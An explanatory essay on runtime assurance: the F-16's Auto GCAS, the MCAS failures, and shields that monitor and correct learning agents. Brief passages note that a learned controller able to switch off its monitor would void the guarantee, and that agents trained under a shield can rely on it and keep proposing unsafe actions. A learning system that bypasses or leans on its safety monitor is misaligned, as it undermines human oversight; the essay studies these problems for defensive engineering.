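Since 2014 the US Air Force has flown F-16 fighters with a runtime assurance system whose primary controller is the pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, steers it away, and returns control to the pilot. It guards against controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft crashes because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Fabara (2012), in *Keeping the warfighter safe*, counts 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

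Engineers first tried warnings. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the F-16 had received six warning systems and that its accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Warnings are useless to an unconscious pilot, and conscious pilots got too many of them. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues reported in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (1998) that pilots quickly learned to ignore the warnings or switched them off.

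An automatic recovery system worked in the early 1990s, but the air force halted the programme. According to Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, the air force reversed that decision after Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the accident records in 2003 and compared them with the hours flown. He found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react at all, not because of combat or mechanical faults.

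### How the recovery works

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, the computer uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on the map, then draws a profile of the highest ground ahead. It also keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began. When that path touches the profile, which includes a safety buffer, Auto GCAS rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, so the pilot feels five times normal weight. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

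This is a Simplex design that simulates its fallback, like the car that simulates its own braking. A fixed minimum altitude would be simpler, but it would work badly. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 400 knots with its wings already level, and its speed stays constant during the pull-up. The height it loses is

(v²/g) × ln((5 − cos γ)/4),

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and γ is the dive angle. In a 10° dive the aircraft needs about 54 feet, in a 30° dive about 470, and in a 60° dive about 1,670. If it is also banked or upside down in the 60° dive, every second spent rolling upright costs another 585 feet. A minimum altitude high enough for the steep dive would make low-level flying impossible. (The F-22 programme did choose a preset altitude, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and kept only the recovery manoeuvre.)

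The F-16 has a single recovery manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance, that it needs little computing, and that pilots trust one they recognise from their own training. Other aircraft need a choice of manoeuvres. Burns's example is a heavily loaded transport plane, which might do better to turn away from a mountain than to try climbing over it.

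In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude" and then "pull up", while his instructor, watching from another jet, told him three times over the radio to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student told Air Force Reserve Command that he woke to the word "recover", saw the ground coming and began to pull up himself. Shapiro reports that the instructor didn't know whether the student or Auto GCAS had saved the jet until he watched the cockpit recording.

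### Why preventing collisions came last

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements in order of priority. Hobbs and colleagues list what each involves, and the table gives some examples.

| Priority | Requirement | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do no harm | The recovery must not injure the pilot or make the aircraft uncontrollable. The pilot can interrupt it. It does not start during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. |
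| 2 | Do not interfere | The recovery does not start during landings. The pilot can switch the system off or choose a lower level of protection. |
| 3 | Prevent collisions | The recovery starts when the predicted path meets the terrain profile, and ends when the aircraft will clear the ground. |

Auto GCAS puts avoiding collisions last among its priorities because it runs on every flight but is needed on very few. Fabara reports a forecast that the system, which was due to be installed on about 640 F-16s, would save 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the fleet. A fault could endanger any of those 640 aircraft at any time. If the navigation unit failed, Auto GCAS might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground, killing a pilot who had been in no danger. Even a low rate of such failures could take more lives than the system saved.

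Avoiding interference with pilots ranks above preventing collisions because pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, and it then prevents no collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably make them turn it off. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, a paper on the system's development, likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

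This order leaves gaps in the protection. A pilot who loses consciousness during a landing or after a navigation failure gets no automatic recovery. The proof for a safety filter requires the fallback to be available at every moment, but the designers deliberately withdrew it wherever they thought it might do more harm than good. Designers of civil systems may choose differently. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a report for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on light aircraft, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) argue that unusual speeds or angles should not block a recovery, even if they make it less likely to succeed.

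### The point at which pilots pull up

To avoid interfering, the designers needed to know when a recovery would annoy a pilot. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and g-loads. Each pilot began a hard recovery when they reached their own comfort limit, then rated its timing, its aggressiveness and their anxiety during it. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that the anxiety ratings helped to identify runs where the pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended.

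The researchers measured the results as "time available", which is zero at the last moment to start a recovery, when the aircraft would just scrape the ground. They settled on a criterion of 1.5 seconds for nuisance recoveries. If Auto GCAS takes over with less than 1.5 seconds available, the recovery does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

Air & Space Forces Magazine describes this as 1.5 seconds from impact, but time available is different from time to impact. In the 60° dive at 400 knots, an aircraft with 1.5 seconds available is still about 2,550 feet up and would hit the ground in 4.4 seconds if it flew straight on. It needs most of that height for the pull-up.

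Burns said that the team designed Auto GCAS to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds available. In the same dive, that leaves roughly 150 to 470 feet to spare. The system therefore waits at least 0.7 seconds past the point where the pilots in the study wanted to act. This delay keeps it from interfering with an alert pilot but leaves less margin for errors in the map, the navigation or the predicted path.

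The 1.5-second criterion is also a model of the pilot. An alert pilot would have pulled up by the time this criterion is met, so a pilot who has not is probably unaware of the danger or unable to respond. Auto GCAS does not measure the pilot's pulse, gaze or grip on the stick. It also does not need to distinguish between loss of consciousness, disorientation and distraction, because the same inference covers all three.

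But the pilots in the study were awake and knew that the exercise was about avoiding the ground. A pilot attacking a target may accept a smaller margin. Auto GCAS has a "norm" mode with buffers that suit most flying and a "min" mode with smaller ones for low-level work, so the pilot can trade some protection for fewer interruptions.

Lyons and colleagues found that the timing limit carries over from one aircraft to another. An aircraft that climbs away more slowly must begin its recovery earlier, but the prediction already accounts for this, and the pilot's preferred margin in seconds stays about the same.

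### Test flights, lives saved and the "98 percent"

Shapiro reports that the research laboratory's tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries, with no failures. Fabara gives more than 2,000 recoveries for the same project, and Air & Space Forces Magazine gives about 1,600 in 141 flight hours. If the 1,670 recoveries were independent and typical of real use, the failure rate would be below about 0.2%, with 95% confidence. But real emergencies are less orderly than planned test dives, so the result is better evidence about the manoeuvre than about every situation in which a pilot might need it.

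The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* has the highest air force count, listing 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved by the system since September 2014. The laboratory's earlier article, *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, reported 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the latest rescue in July 2020. An undated page from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, lists 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (May 2026) described continuing work to expand and upgrade the system but gave no new total.

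Even the air force's lower figure of 12 pilots saved exceeds the 10 that Fabara forecast for the fleet's remaining life. Counting a rescue means judging that the pilot would otherwise have died. That is hard to doubt when the pilot was unconscious seconds from the ground, but less certain when the pilot was awake and already pulling on the stick, as the first pilot credited to the system was. He pulled 7 g, more than Auto GCAS would have used.

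Many accounts of Auto GCAS give a figure of 98%, but they use it to mean different things. *Helping Pilots Avoid the Ground* (2007), a news item, calls it a demonstrated effectiveness rate. Hobbs and colleagues call it the system's reliability, and the research laboratory writes that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal ground collisions. Lyons and colleagues are the most precise, writing that the designers meant the system to prevent up to 98% of the ground collisions that had happened in the past.

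The number is best read as an estimate of how many past accidents Auto GCAS would have prevented. It cannot be a service record, because it was in circulation seven years before the F-16 fleet got the system. It is also not the share of test recoveries that worked, which was 100% by Shapiro's account. The estimate applies to future accidents only if pilots keep flying as they did before.

### Trust and the off switch

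A pilot who is sure that Auto GCAS will always step in could fly lower or dive more steeply than before. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might even use the system as a combat tool. The cockpit display could encourage this. It shows two arrows that move towards each other as the aircraft approaches the point of recovery and meet when the system is about to act. The arrows let pilots anticipate a recovery, but they also show how much closer to the ground a pilot can go.

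Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about what made them trust the system. The lack of false alarms mattered most. The pilots also valued the arrows, the reliability they had seen in tests, and a recovery manoeuvre much like the one they would have flown. These pilots had watched the system work many times, so the findings may not hold for squadron pilots who know it mainly from training.

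The off switch also increased trust, according to Hobbs and colleagues. But the switch conflicts with the no-bypass rule that the primary controller must have no way around the monitor. If the primary controller is a neural network, an off switch it could operate would void the guarantee. If the primary controller is a pilot, the switch may still be the safer choice, because pilots who know they can turn the system off are more willing to leave it on.

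The pilot can also interrupt a recovery at any time, which is essential if the recovery is a mistake. But a disoriented pilot may not know which way is up, so a correct recovery can feel wrong. Auto GCAS cannot distinguish an informed interruption from a confused one, so either will stop the recovery. A disoriented pilot who recognises the problem can also start a recovery manually.

### When the danger is another aircraft

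Pulling up to avoid the ground may carry a jet into an aircraft above. The research laboratory therefore developed a companion, the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System, which chooses among nine manoeuvres. One pushes the nose down, one locks the controls until the danger has passed, and the other seven combine rolling and pulling in different ways. The aircraft exchange data by radio to coordinate which manoeuvre each will fly.

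Combining the two systems required ranking their commands, which can conflict because a dive to avoid another jet may take the aircraft into the ground. The laboratory showed in 2017 that a combined version worked in flight. That version still lacked a fast, encrypted data link suitable for operations, according to the laboratory's article on the congressional report.

The air-collision system also protects only aircraft that share data with each other. Burns's team designed it for training flights, in which F-16s often carry a pod that can transmit the data. Air & Space Forces Magazine mentions an F-16 that hit a civilian Cessna during a training flight, killing both people in the Cessna. Such a system could not have protected them, because small private planes do not carry the pod.

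### MCAS and the pilot who was supposed to respond

Auto GCAS was designed to work when the pilot does not respond, whereas an automatic function on the Boeing 737 MAX depended on pilots responding correctly and quickly. That function contributed to the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 346 people in total.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and if it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. A function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, countered the engines' effect by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

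MCAS added a nose-down command when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off, and the measured angle of attack was too high. It took that measurement from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. It was not a Simplex design, because it did not test the pilots' commands against a safe set or switch to a verified fallback.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report that on the Lion Air flight, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the crew used the electric trim switches to bring it back up, and a few seconds after they stopped, MCAS pushed it down again. The crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

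Boeing's safety assessment had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". This rested on the assumption that pilots would notice the movement, pull back on the control column, trim the aircraft and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure to cut power to the stabiliser motor.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this assumption in a September 2019 report on pilots' responses to multiple alerts. Boeing had tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not simulated the failed sensor that could cause the movement. In the accidents, the bad sensor also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts about unreliable airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to work out what was wrong amid these warnings, and the NTSB found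 that their responses did not match Boeing's assumptions.

The Lion Air aircraft had shown the same fault on its previous flight. That crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely at their destination. So crews could make the expected response, but a safety case can rely on it only if they do so dependably. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

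The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked for a review of safety assessments that assume pilots will respond promptly and correctly, to account for every alert that a failure would set off. It also asked the FAA to develop better methods for testing such assumptions, with help from human-factors experts, and cockpit tools that help crews see which problem to deal with first. When the FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and to activate only once each time the angle of attack rose too high. Pilots also had to be able to overpower it with the control column alone.

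The designs of Auto GCAS and MCAS both rely on assumptions about what pilots do. If pilots are happy to pull up later than the 1995 study suggests, Auto GCAS will annoy them, but if they respond to an MCAS fault later than Boeing expected, the aircraft may crash. The Auto GCAS researchers measured pilots in real dives towards the ground, the situation in which the system would act, whereas Boeing's simulator tests left out most of what the accident crews saw and heard.

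A ground-collision system could still fail as MCAS did. LeClair and colleagues propose that in light aircraft it should act only through a separate autopilot, which would limit how sharply a faulty command could move the controls. Even then, they write, a single failure could easily become catastrophic without clear alerts and a timely response from the pilot. A civil Auto GCAS would therefore need its own evidence about how pilots respond when it malfunctions.

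### Learned controllers under a monitor

ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishes F3269, a standard for using runtime assurance with aircraft functions that nobody can fully verify. ASTM issued it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and widened it in 2021 to aircraft systems in general. The standard follows the Simplex pattern and requires developers to verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback to a level based on the possible harm.

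NASA designed a software framework with this standard in mind, and Blackbird Aerospace flew the framework's ground-collision module in a light aircraft with a commercial autopilot. LeClair and colleagues report 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours. The system avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents and caused few nuisance activations, although the tests exposed critical deficiencies in the software. The same kind of monitor could guard a learned controller.

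The monitor needs something precise to check. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, gives the example of an autopilot that must stay inside a marked area. A monitor can compare the aircraft's position with the boundary, but it cannot check in the same way whether an image classifier has correctly identified a Persian cat. Nobody has defined exactly which pictures show one, which is why the network learned from examples. Goodloe recommends starting with tasks that engineers can specify, such as collision avoidance. Where they cannot specify the learned part, they may still be able to specify what the whole aircraft must do to remain safe.

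Darren Cofer and colleagues' 2020 paper, "Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing", describes a demonstration in which a neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway's centreline, and a controller steered by those estimates. Although no formula defines the correct reading of every possible runway image, staying on the runway is easy to define, and a monitor can check it if it has another way to find the aircraft's position.

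Cofer and colleagues based the system on the 2017 edition of F3269, used several different kinds of monitor, and generated critical parts of the software from formal specifications. In their demonstration, the architecture kept the aircraft safe even when the network had defects. This shows that the parts can work together, but it does not provide the failure rate that a certification case would need.

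Taxiing is also easier to protect than flying, because an aircraft on the ground can stop. Stopping is usually the safest response to unreliable steering for the people on board, but an aircraft stopped on the runway endangers those in the next one due to land. A monitor that measures only the distance from the centreline would not detect this danger, so the design would also have to warn the control tower or get the aircraft off the runway.

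When Goodloe wrote, in about 2022, civil aviation had no regulatory guidance for assuring systems of this kind. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use, and favours starting with lower-risk applications. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, and took comments into early 2026. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

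Any automatic override has some chance of causing an accident, a problem regulators will face with learned controllers too. LeClair and colleagues argue that the FAA should accept a small risk of this kind from Auto GCAS if the system prevents many more accidents than it causes, as the FAA already does for the systems that tell airline pilots how to avoid other aircraft. Their proposal is not FAA policy. To apply this test, regulators would have to estimate how many accidents the system would prevent and how many it would cause. The number it would cause depends partly on how pilots react when the override is wrong.

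## Shields in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning agent will try harmful actions because it can only discover that they are harmful by trial and error. This does no damage in a video game, which can be restarted, but a robot arm learning to place parts in a factory could strike the worker beside it many times before it learned from the penalties to stop. Developers therefore usually train such agents in simulation, but a simulation never matches the real machine exactly, and an agent that keeps learning on the real machine will keep experimenting there.

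A shield filters an agent's actions both during and after training, so the agent explores only safe ones. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed how a computer can derive the shield from a designer's written rule and rough model of the environment, finding the safe set and the safe actions together. In the original Simplex design, engineers had to build a fallback and then work out which states it could recover from.

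### From a written rule to a shield

The paper's running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way, so an agent has to learn when to open and close the inlet valve. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

The designer writes these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds terms for time to ordinary logic. G means "always" and X means "at the next step", which here is one second later. The rule against overflowing is G(level < 100). The rule for a valve that has just closed is

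G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

In words, if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must also be closed two and three seconds from now. The method covers only rules whose violations show up after a finite time, such as "the tank never overflows". It doesn't cover "the tank is eventually full", because no finite record could prove that false.

The next step is a coarse model of the tank. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open and not at all when it is closed, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre a second. The model has no heater, temperatures or probabilities. It may allow behaviour that the real tank never shows, but it must include everything the real tank can do.

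The computer then treats the rule and the model as a game between two players. The environment player picks the flows, within the model's limits, and the system player picks the valve position. The system player loses if the play ever breaks the rule. To solve the game, the computer starts with the set of all states that satisfy the rule and deletes every state from which the environment player can force the play out of the set. Because the set is now smaller, the environment player may be able to force the play out from other states too. The computer therefore repeats the deletion until there are no more states to delete. The remaining states form the winning region, the game's version of the safe set. The shield allows an action if it leads into the winning region whatever the environment player does.

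### The tank by hand

The tank problem is simple enough to solve by hand. We count in whole litres and assume for now that the tank is allowed to be completely full or completely empty. The level rises by 0 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 when it is closed. The danger comes from the seconds during which the agent is not allowed to switch the valve.

| Seconds the valve must still stay put | Valve open: highest safe level | Valve closed: lowest safe level |
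|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 98 | 1 |
| 2 | 96 | 2 |
| 3 (the agent is about to switch) | 94 | 3 |

The last row gives the shield's rule for switching. The agent may open the valve only at 94 litres or below, and close it only at 3 litres or above. If it opened the valve at 95 litres, the level could rise to 97, 99 and then 101 litres before the agent was allowed to close it again.

Alshiekh and colleagues' own shield forbids opening above 93 litres and, when the tank runs low, keeps filling it until it reaches 4. The difference comes from their rules, which require the level to stay strictly between 0 and 100. In whole litres that means 1 to 99, and 99 − 6 is 93 while 1 + 3 is 4. Their game has 602 states. (One hundred levels, times six valve conditions, plus one end state for each player, gives the same number.)

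For some rules, no shield exists. Three seconds of full inflow would overflow a 5-litre tank even if it started empty, so the agent could never safely open the valve, and with the valve closed the tank may run dry. The computer would delete every state, which is useful to learn before installing the tank.

### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of the safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield acts after the choice and replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, so it also works with a trained agent that cannot take such a list as input. Designers of language-model agents that use tools have borrowed both forms.

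The shield's replacement action can be clumsy because the basic construction makes an "arbitrary but fixed" choice from the winning region. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent submit a ranking of actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe action. The agent can also learn from several entries in the ranking at once.

When the shield replaces an unsafe action, the agent can either record a penalty for the action it proposed or credit that action with the reward the replacement received. If it credits the reward, unsafe actions can become part of its best policy, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this provided the shield stays on permanently. They set the same condition for penalties, which discourage unsafe proposals but do not guarantee that the agent stops making them.

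They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, that action could lead to a violation that no later choice would be certain to prevent. How much the shield must interfere therefore depends on the model. If the designer had known only that the inflow was between 0 and 10 litres a second, the same proof would hold for a shield that forbade opening the valve above 70 litres.

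### Faster learning, with a caution

Alshiekh and colleagues tried shields in four settings. In one, a robot on a 9-by-9 grid had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. In another, the grid was larger and the robot also had to avoid a second agent that circled the centre. Building the shield took 2 seconds for the first grid and 0.6 seconds for the larger one. Only the unshielded robots collected negative rewards. On the larger grid, only a shielded robot that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best route.

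A shield may need to measure very little. In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive round a block. The car's state had four variables, but the shield received only the side on which a wall was less than 60 pixels away. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing when training ended. In the tank experiment, shielded and unshielded agents both reached the best policy, but the shielded ones got there much sooner. In *Seaquest*, an Atari game about a submarine, the shield enforced its rules without changing the score.

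The claims about speed need some care. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tried to reproduce published results on safe reinforcement learning from the original code (they do not name the papers). They found that some safe methods had started from easier positions than the methods they were compared with, or had better-tuned settings. Some comparisons also made the unprotected agents keep learning after a crash that no real machine would survive. Once they corrected for such differences, almost all of the claimed improvement disappeared. The safety guarantee comes from the proof, so it doesn't depend on these comparisons.

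### Do agents come to depend on the monitor?

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, ten for each combination of task, learning algorithm, monitor and training method, and tested each agent both with the monitor on and with it off.

The most informative task was docking one spacecraft with another in two dimensions. The agent started 100 to 150 metres away and had to get within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. The monitor enforced a speed limit that fell as the craft came closer. The table gives the results for PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with a monitor that simulates its fallback. I calculated the last column from the averages in the paper's appendix.

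| How the agents trained | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off | Violations per 100 steps, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 45 |
| No monitor, penalty for violations | 91% | 93% | 0.1 |
| Monitor, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 84 |
| Monitor, penalty for each intervention | 73% | 46% | 36 |
| Monitor, with its command recorded as the agent's own | 2% | 0% | 68 |

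Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if its results drop sharply without the monitor, and they conclude that training with one always carries this risk. Their clearest example is the fall from 92% to 34%. But the agents in the top row also fell, from 73% to 27%, and they can't have learned to depend on a monitor because they had never trained with one. A simpler explanation for both drops is that the agents never learned to keep to the speed limit, because their rewards didn't account for it.

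Better evidence for dependence comes from a monitor that makes minimal alterations using a precomputed safe set. Agents that trained with the monitor and received no penalty docked 96% of the time with it and 23% without it. Without it, they did worse than agents that had trained alone, which docked 37% of the time, although results varied a good deal between random starting points.

Docking rates can also hide an agent's dependence on the monitor. With a monitor that switches outright and uses a precomputed safe set, agents trained without penalties for interventions docked 85% of the time with the monitor and 83% without it, but without it they broke the speed limit on about two steps in three. Agents penalized for each intervention during training docked 89% of the time and broke the limit about once in 560 steps.

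The bottom row of the table matches Phan and colleagues' pendulum results, in which networks trained on substituted commands never learned to avoid the bad ones. Hamilton and colleagues recommend penalizing the monitor's interventions if training has to be safe, and using penalties without a monitor if it does not. Their results for SAC, the other algorithm, are little help in judging these methods for two-dimensional docking, because those agents docked in fewer than 6% of runs under every training setup.

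*Learning When to Act* (2026) offers stronger support for training with a monitor. Removing both the monitor and its penalty from training roughly doubled a measure of how far the plant strayed for a cart with a pole, and tripled it for a small drone. Because both were removed together, the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

While the monitor stays on, a dependent agent is safe but often interrupted. The agents in the third row of the table triggered the monitor on 28% of their steps. In a spacecraft these interventions waste fuel, but in a vehicle each one might be an emergency stop with people on board.

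### When the guarantee is a probability

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to harm, however unlikely. In many settings every action carries some risk, so no such shield exists. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replace "never" with a comparison between actions. For each action, a program computes the lowest probability of harm that the agent could still achieve if it took that action and then behaved as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if

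δ × (risk of this action) ≤ (risk of the safest action),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. At δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and at δ = 0 everything does.

At δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one, so it permits more risk in states where even the safest action is dangerous. If the safest action carries a 1% risk, the limit is 2%, but if it carries a 30% risk, the limit is 60%. If some action carries no risk, the shield blocks every action that carries any.

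The method was tested on *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The program looked only ten steps ahead, because the chance of eventually being caught is often 100% whatever the player does. The reported results are averages over 300 training games.

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without | Games won with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
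| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, ten steps are too few to keep the player from being surrounded. In a simulated warehouse, where a forklift had to avoid other forklifts, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of completed runs from 16% to 71%.

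Comparing actions one at a time does not limit the total risk. Suppose a delivery robot must make two crossings, and at each the careful way has a 4% chance of a collision and the quick way 8%. (Real figures would be far smaller.) With δ = 0.5, the shield allows the quick way at both. The total risk is then 1 − 0.92², or 15.4%, compared with 7.8% if the robot is careful at both. If the owner set a 12% limit on total risk, the robot could take the quick way at one crossing, for a total of 11.7%, but not at both. Whether the quick way is acceptable at the second crossing therefore depends on which way the robot took at the first, which this shield does not record.

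*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that, even with a record of past events, a shield cannot always enforce a safety rule without interfering with agents that already obey it. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities.) The paper's counterexample amounts to a coin toss that sends the agent into one of two rooms. Each room has a harmless action and a disastrous one, and the rule allows at most a 50% chance of disaster. An agent that would choose the disastrous action in only one of the rooms obeys the rule, but an agent that would choose it in both breaks the rule. The shield can observe which action the agent chooses in the room it enters, but not which it would have chosen in the other. If the shield allows the disastrous action in both rooms, it is unsafe,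 and if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an agent that obeys the rule.

No shield can therefore guarantee a limit on the total risk and also leave every acceptable agent alone, as classical shields do. Heck and colleagues examine several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about everything it has not observed, and in their experiments it allowed the same actions as a classical shield. An optimistic shield assumes the best and blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its safety guarantee is weaker. They do better by building up permissions from a log of what agents have tried to do, adding one only if the total risk stays within the limit. This keeps the guarantee and allows considerably more, but it can require a very large log.

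### Hidden states and learned models

Every shield so far needs a model and a way to tell which state the system is in. For video games and simulators, the model can come from the program itself. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model automatically, so the user never has to read it. The tool computes the risk of every action in every state and gives the agent a list of the actions whose risk is below a chosen limit, such as 1% or 0.1%. This is convenient when the environment is software, but a street has no program from which to generate a model.

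The oldest obstacle to shielding is the size of the model. A full model of one *Pac-Man* maze has about 10⁵⁰ states. Jansen and colleagues reduced this to about 10¹² by leaving out the dots, which affect the score but not the danger. They then examined only the states within ten steps and treated each ghost separately. The computation for the largest maze still took about six hours on one processor core.

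Hidden information makes the problem larger again. If several states look the same to the agent, the shield must track the set of states the agent might be in and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. Ten states that look alike can form 1,023 sets, and thirty can form more than a billion. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) deals with this by building several small, connected shields, each of which handles only a limited number of possibilities.

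A shield that blocks every action that could lead to harm will stop the car for as long as a pedestrian stands at the kerb, because she might step out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) avoids this by making dangerous actions less likely instead of blocking them. It multiplies the agent's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose an agent would drive on with probability 0.9 and brake with probability 0.1, and the sensors give an 80% chance that somebody is in the way. Driving on gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and braking gets 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, so after rescaling the car drives on 64% of the time. A more reckless agent would drive on more often, so the result depends on how good the agent is, which runtime assurance was meant to avoid. However, the agent can learn smoothly from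 the shield, and the method comes with a proof that learning converges.

A shield can be built from data when no model of the environment is available. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) starts from a small safe set that the designer already trusts. The agent explores under that shield and collects data, which the method uses to construct a larger set. The larger set replaces the old one only if it passes a test on a separate batch of data, because a set fitted to one batch will naturally look safe when tested on that same batch. The method assumes that the environment has a particular linear structure, and it still needs the designer to supply the first safe set.

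### Where people enter the game

None of these experiments involved real people, but the method can include people as part of the environment player or in the rule.

If people are the environment player, the model has to include every move they might make. The moving agent on Alshiekh and colleagues' larger grid circled the centre, and the shield had an exact model of it, but a person could go anywhere. Two pursuers are known to be able to always catch a single quarry of the same speed on an open grid. So if the designer allows people any move and counts any contact as a loss, two people on the floor leave the winning region empty and no shield exists, even though people rarely chase robots. The designer has to assume that people are less adversarial, or decide that a person walking into a stationary robot is not a failure.

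A milder assumption about the environment can be wrong. If the environment makes a move that the model excludes, the construction counts the game as won by the system player, because the shield is only guaranteed to work in environments that fit the model. It merges all such cases into a single state from which the system player always wins. Read literally, this means that the shield allows every action after a pedestrian takes one unforeseen step. A real installation would need a separate fallback for such cases.

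Jansen and colleagues come nearest to a model of people, because they learn the other agents' behaviour from observation. They count how often each agent makes each move given the player's rough position, such as near or far and north or south, and turn the counts into probabilities. A move that nobody has observed therefore gets a probability of zero. If 200 people have used a crossing and none has turned back halfway, the shield treats turning back as impossible, although the true rate could easily be 1%. The probabilities are also accurate only if behaviour stays the same, and people who find out that a robot always gives way may start walking straight at it.

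Treating each ghost separately has a similar weakness when people take the place of the ghosts. Jansen and colleagues combine the separate risks as if they were independent, but a parent may run into the road after a child. They also propose relaxing the shield when the agent stops making progress. For a robot held up by a crowd, this would mean accepting more risk to people because they are in the way.

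Putting people in the rule is more direct. A designer could write "if a person is in the next square, do not move into it", provided that a detector reports whether someone is there. The wording of the rule then determines which people are considered and for what purpose. In one of Jansen and colleagues' examples, a taxi must keep its chance of hitting other traffic below 0.5%. The safety model includes the other road users but omits the passengers, because they are represented as tokens that earn a reward at pick-up and drop-off, and the model leaves tokens out. The shield therefore doesn't limit how roughly the taxi brakes. In *Seaquest*, the rule forbids the submarine to surface when it has plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers on board. The rule counts the divers who have been picked up but has no term for those still in the water.

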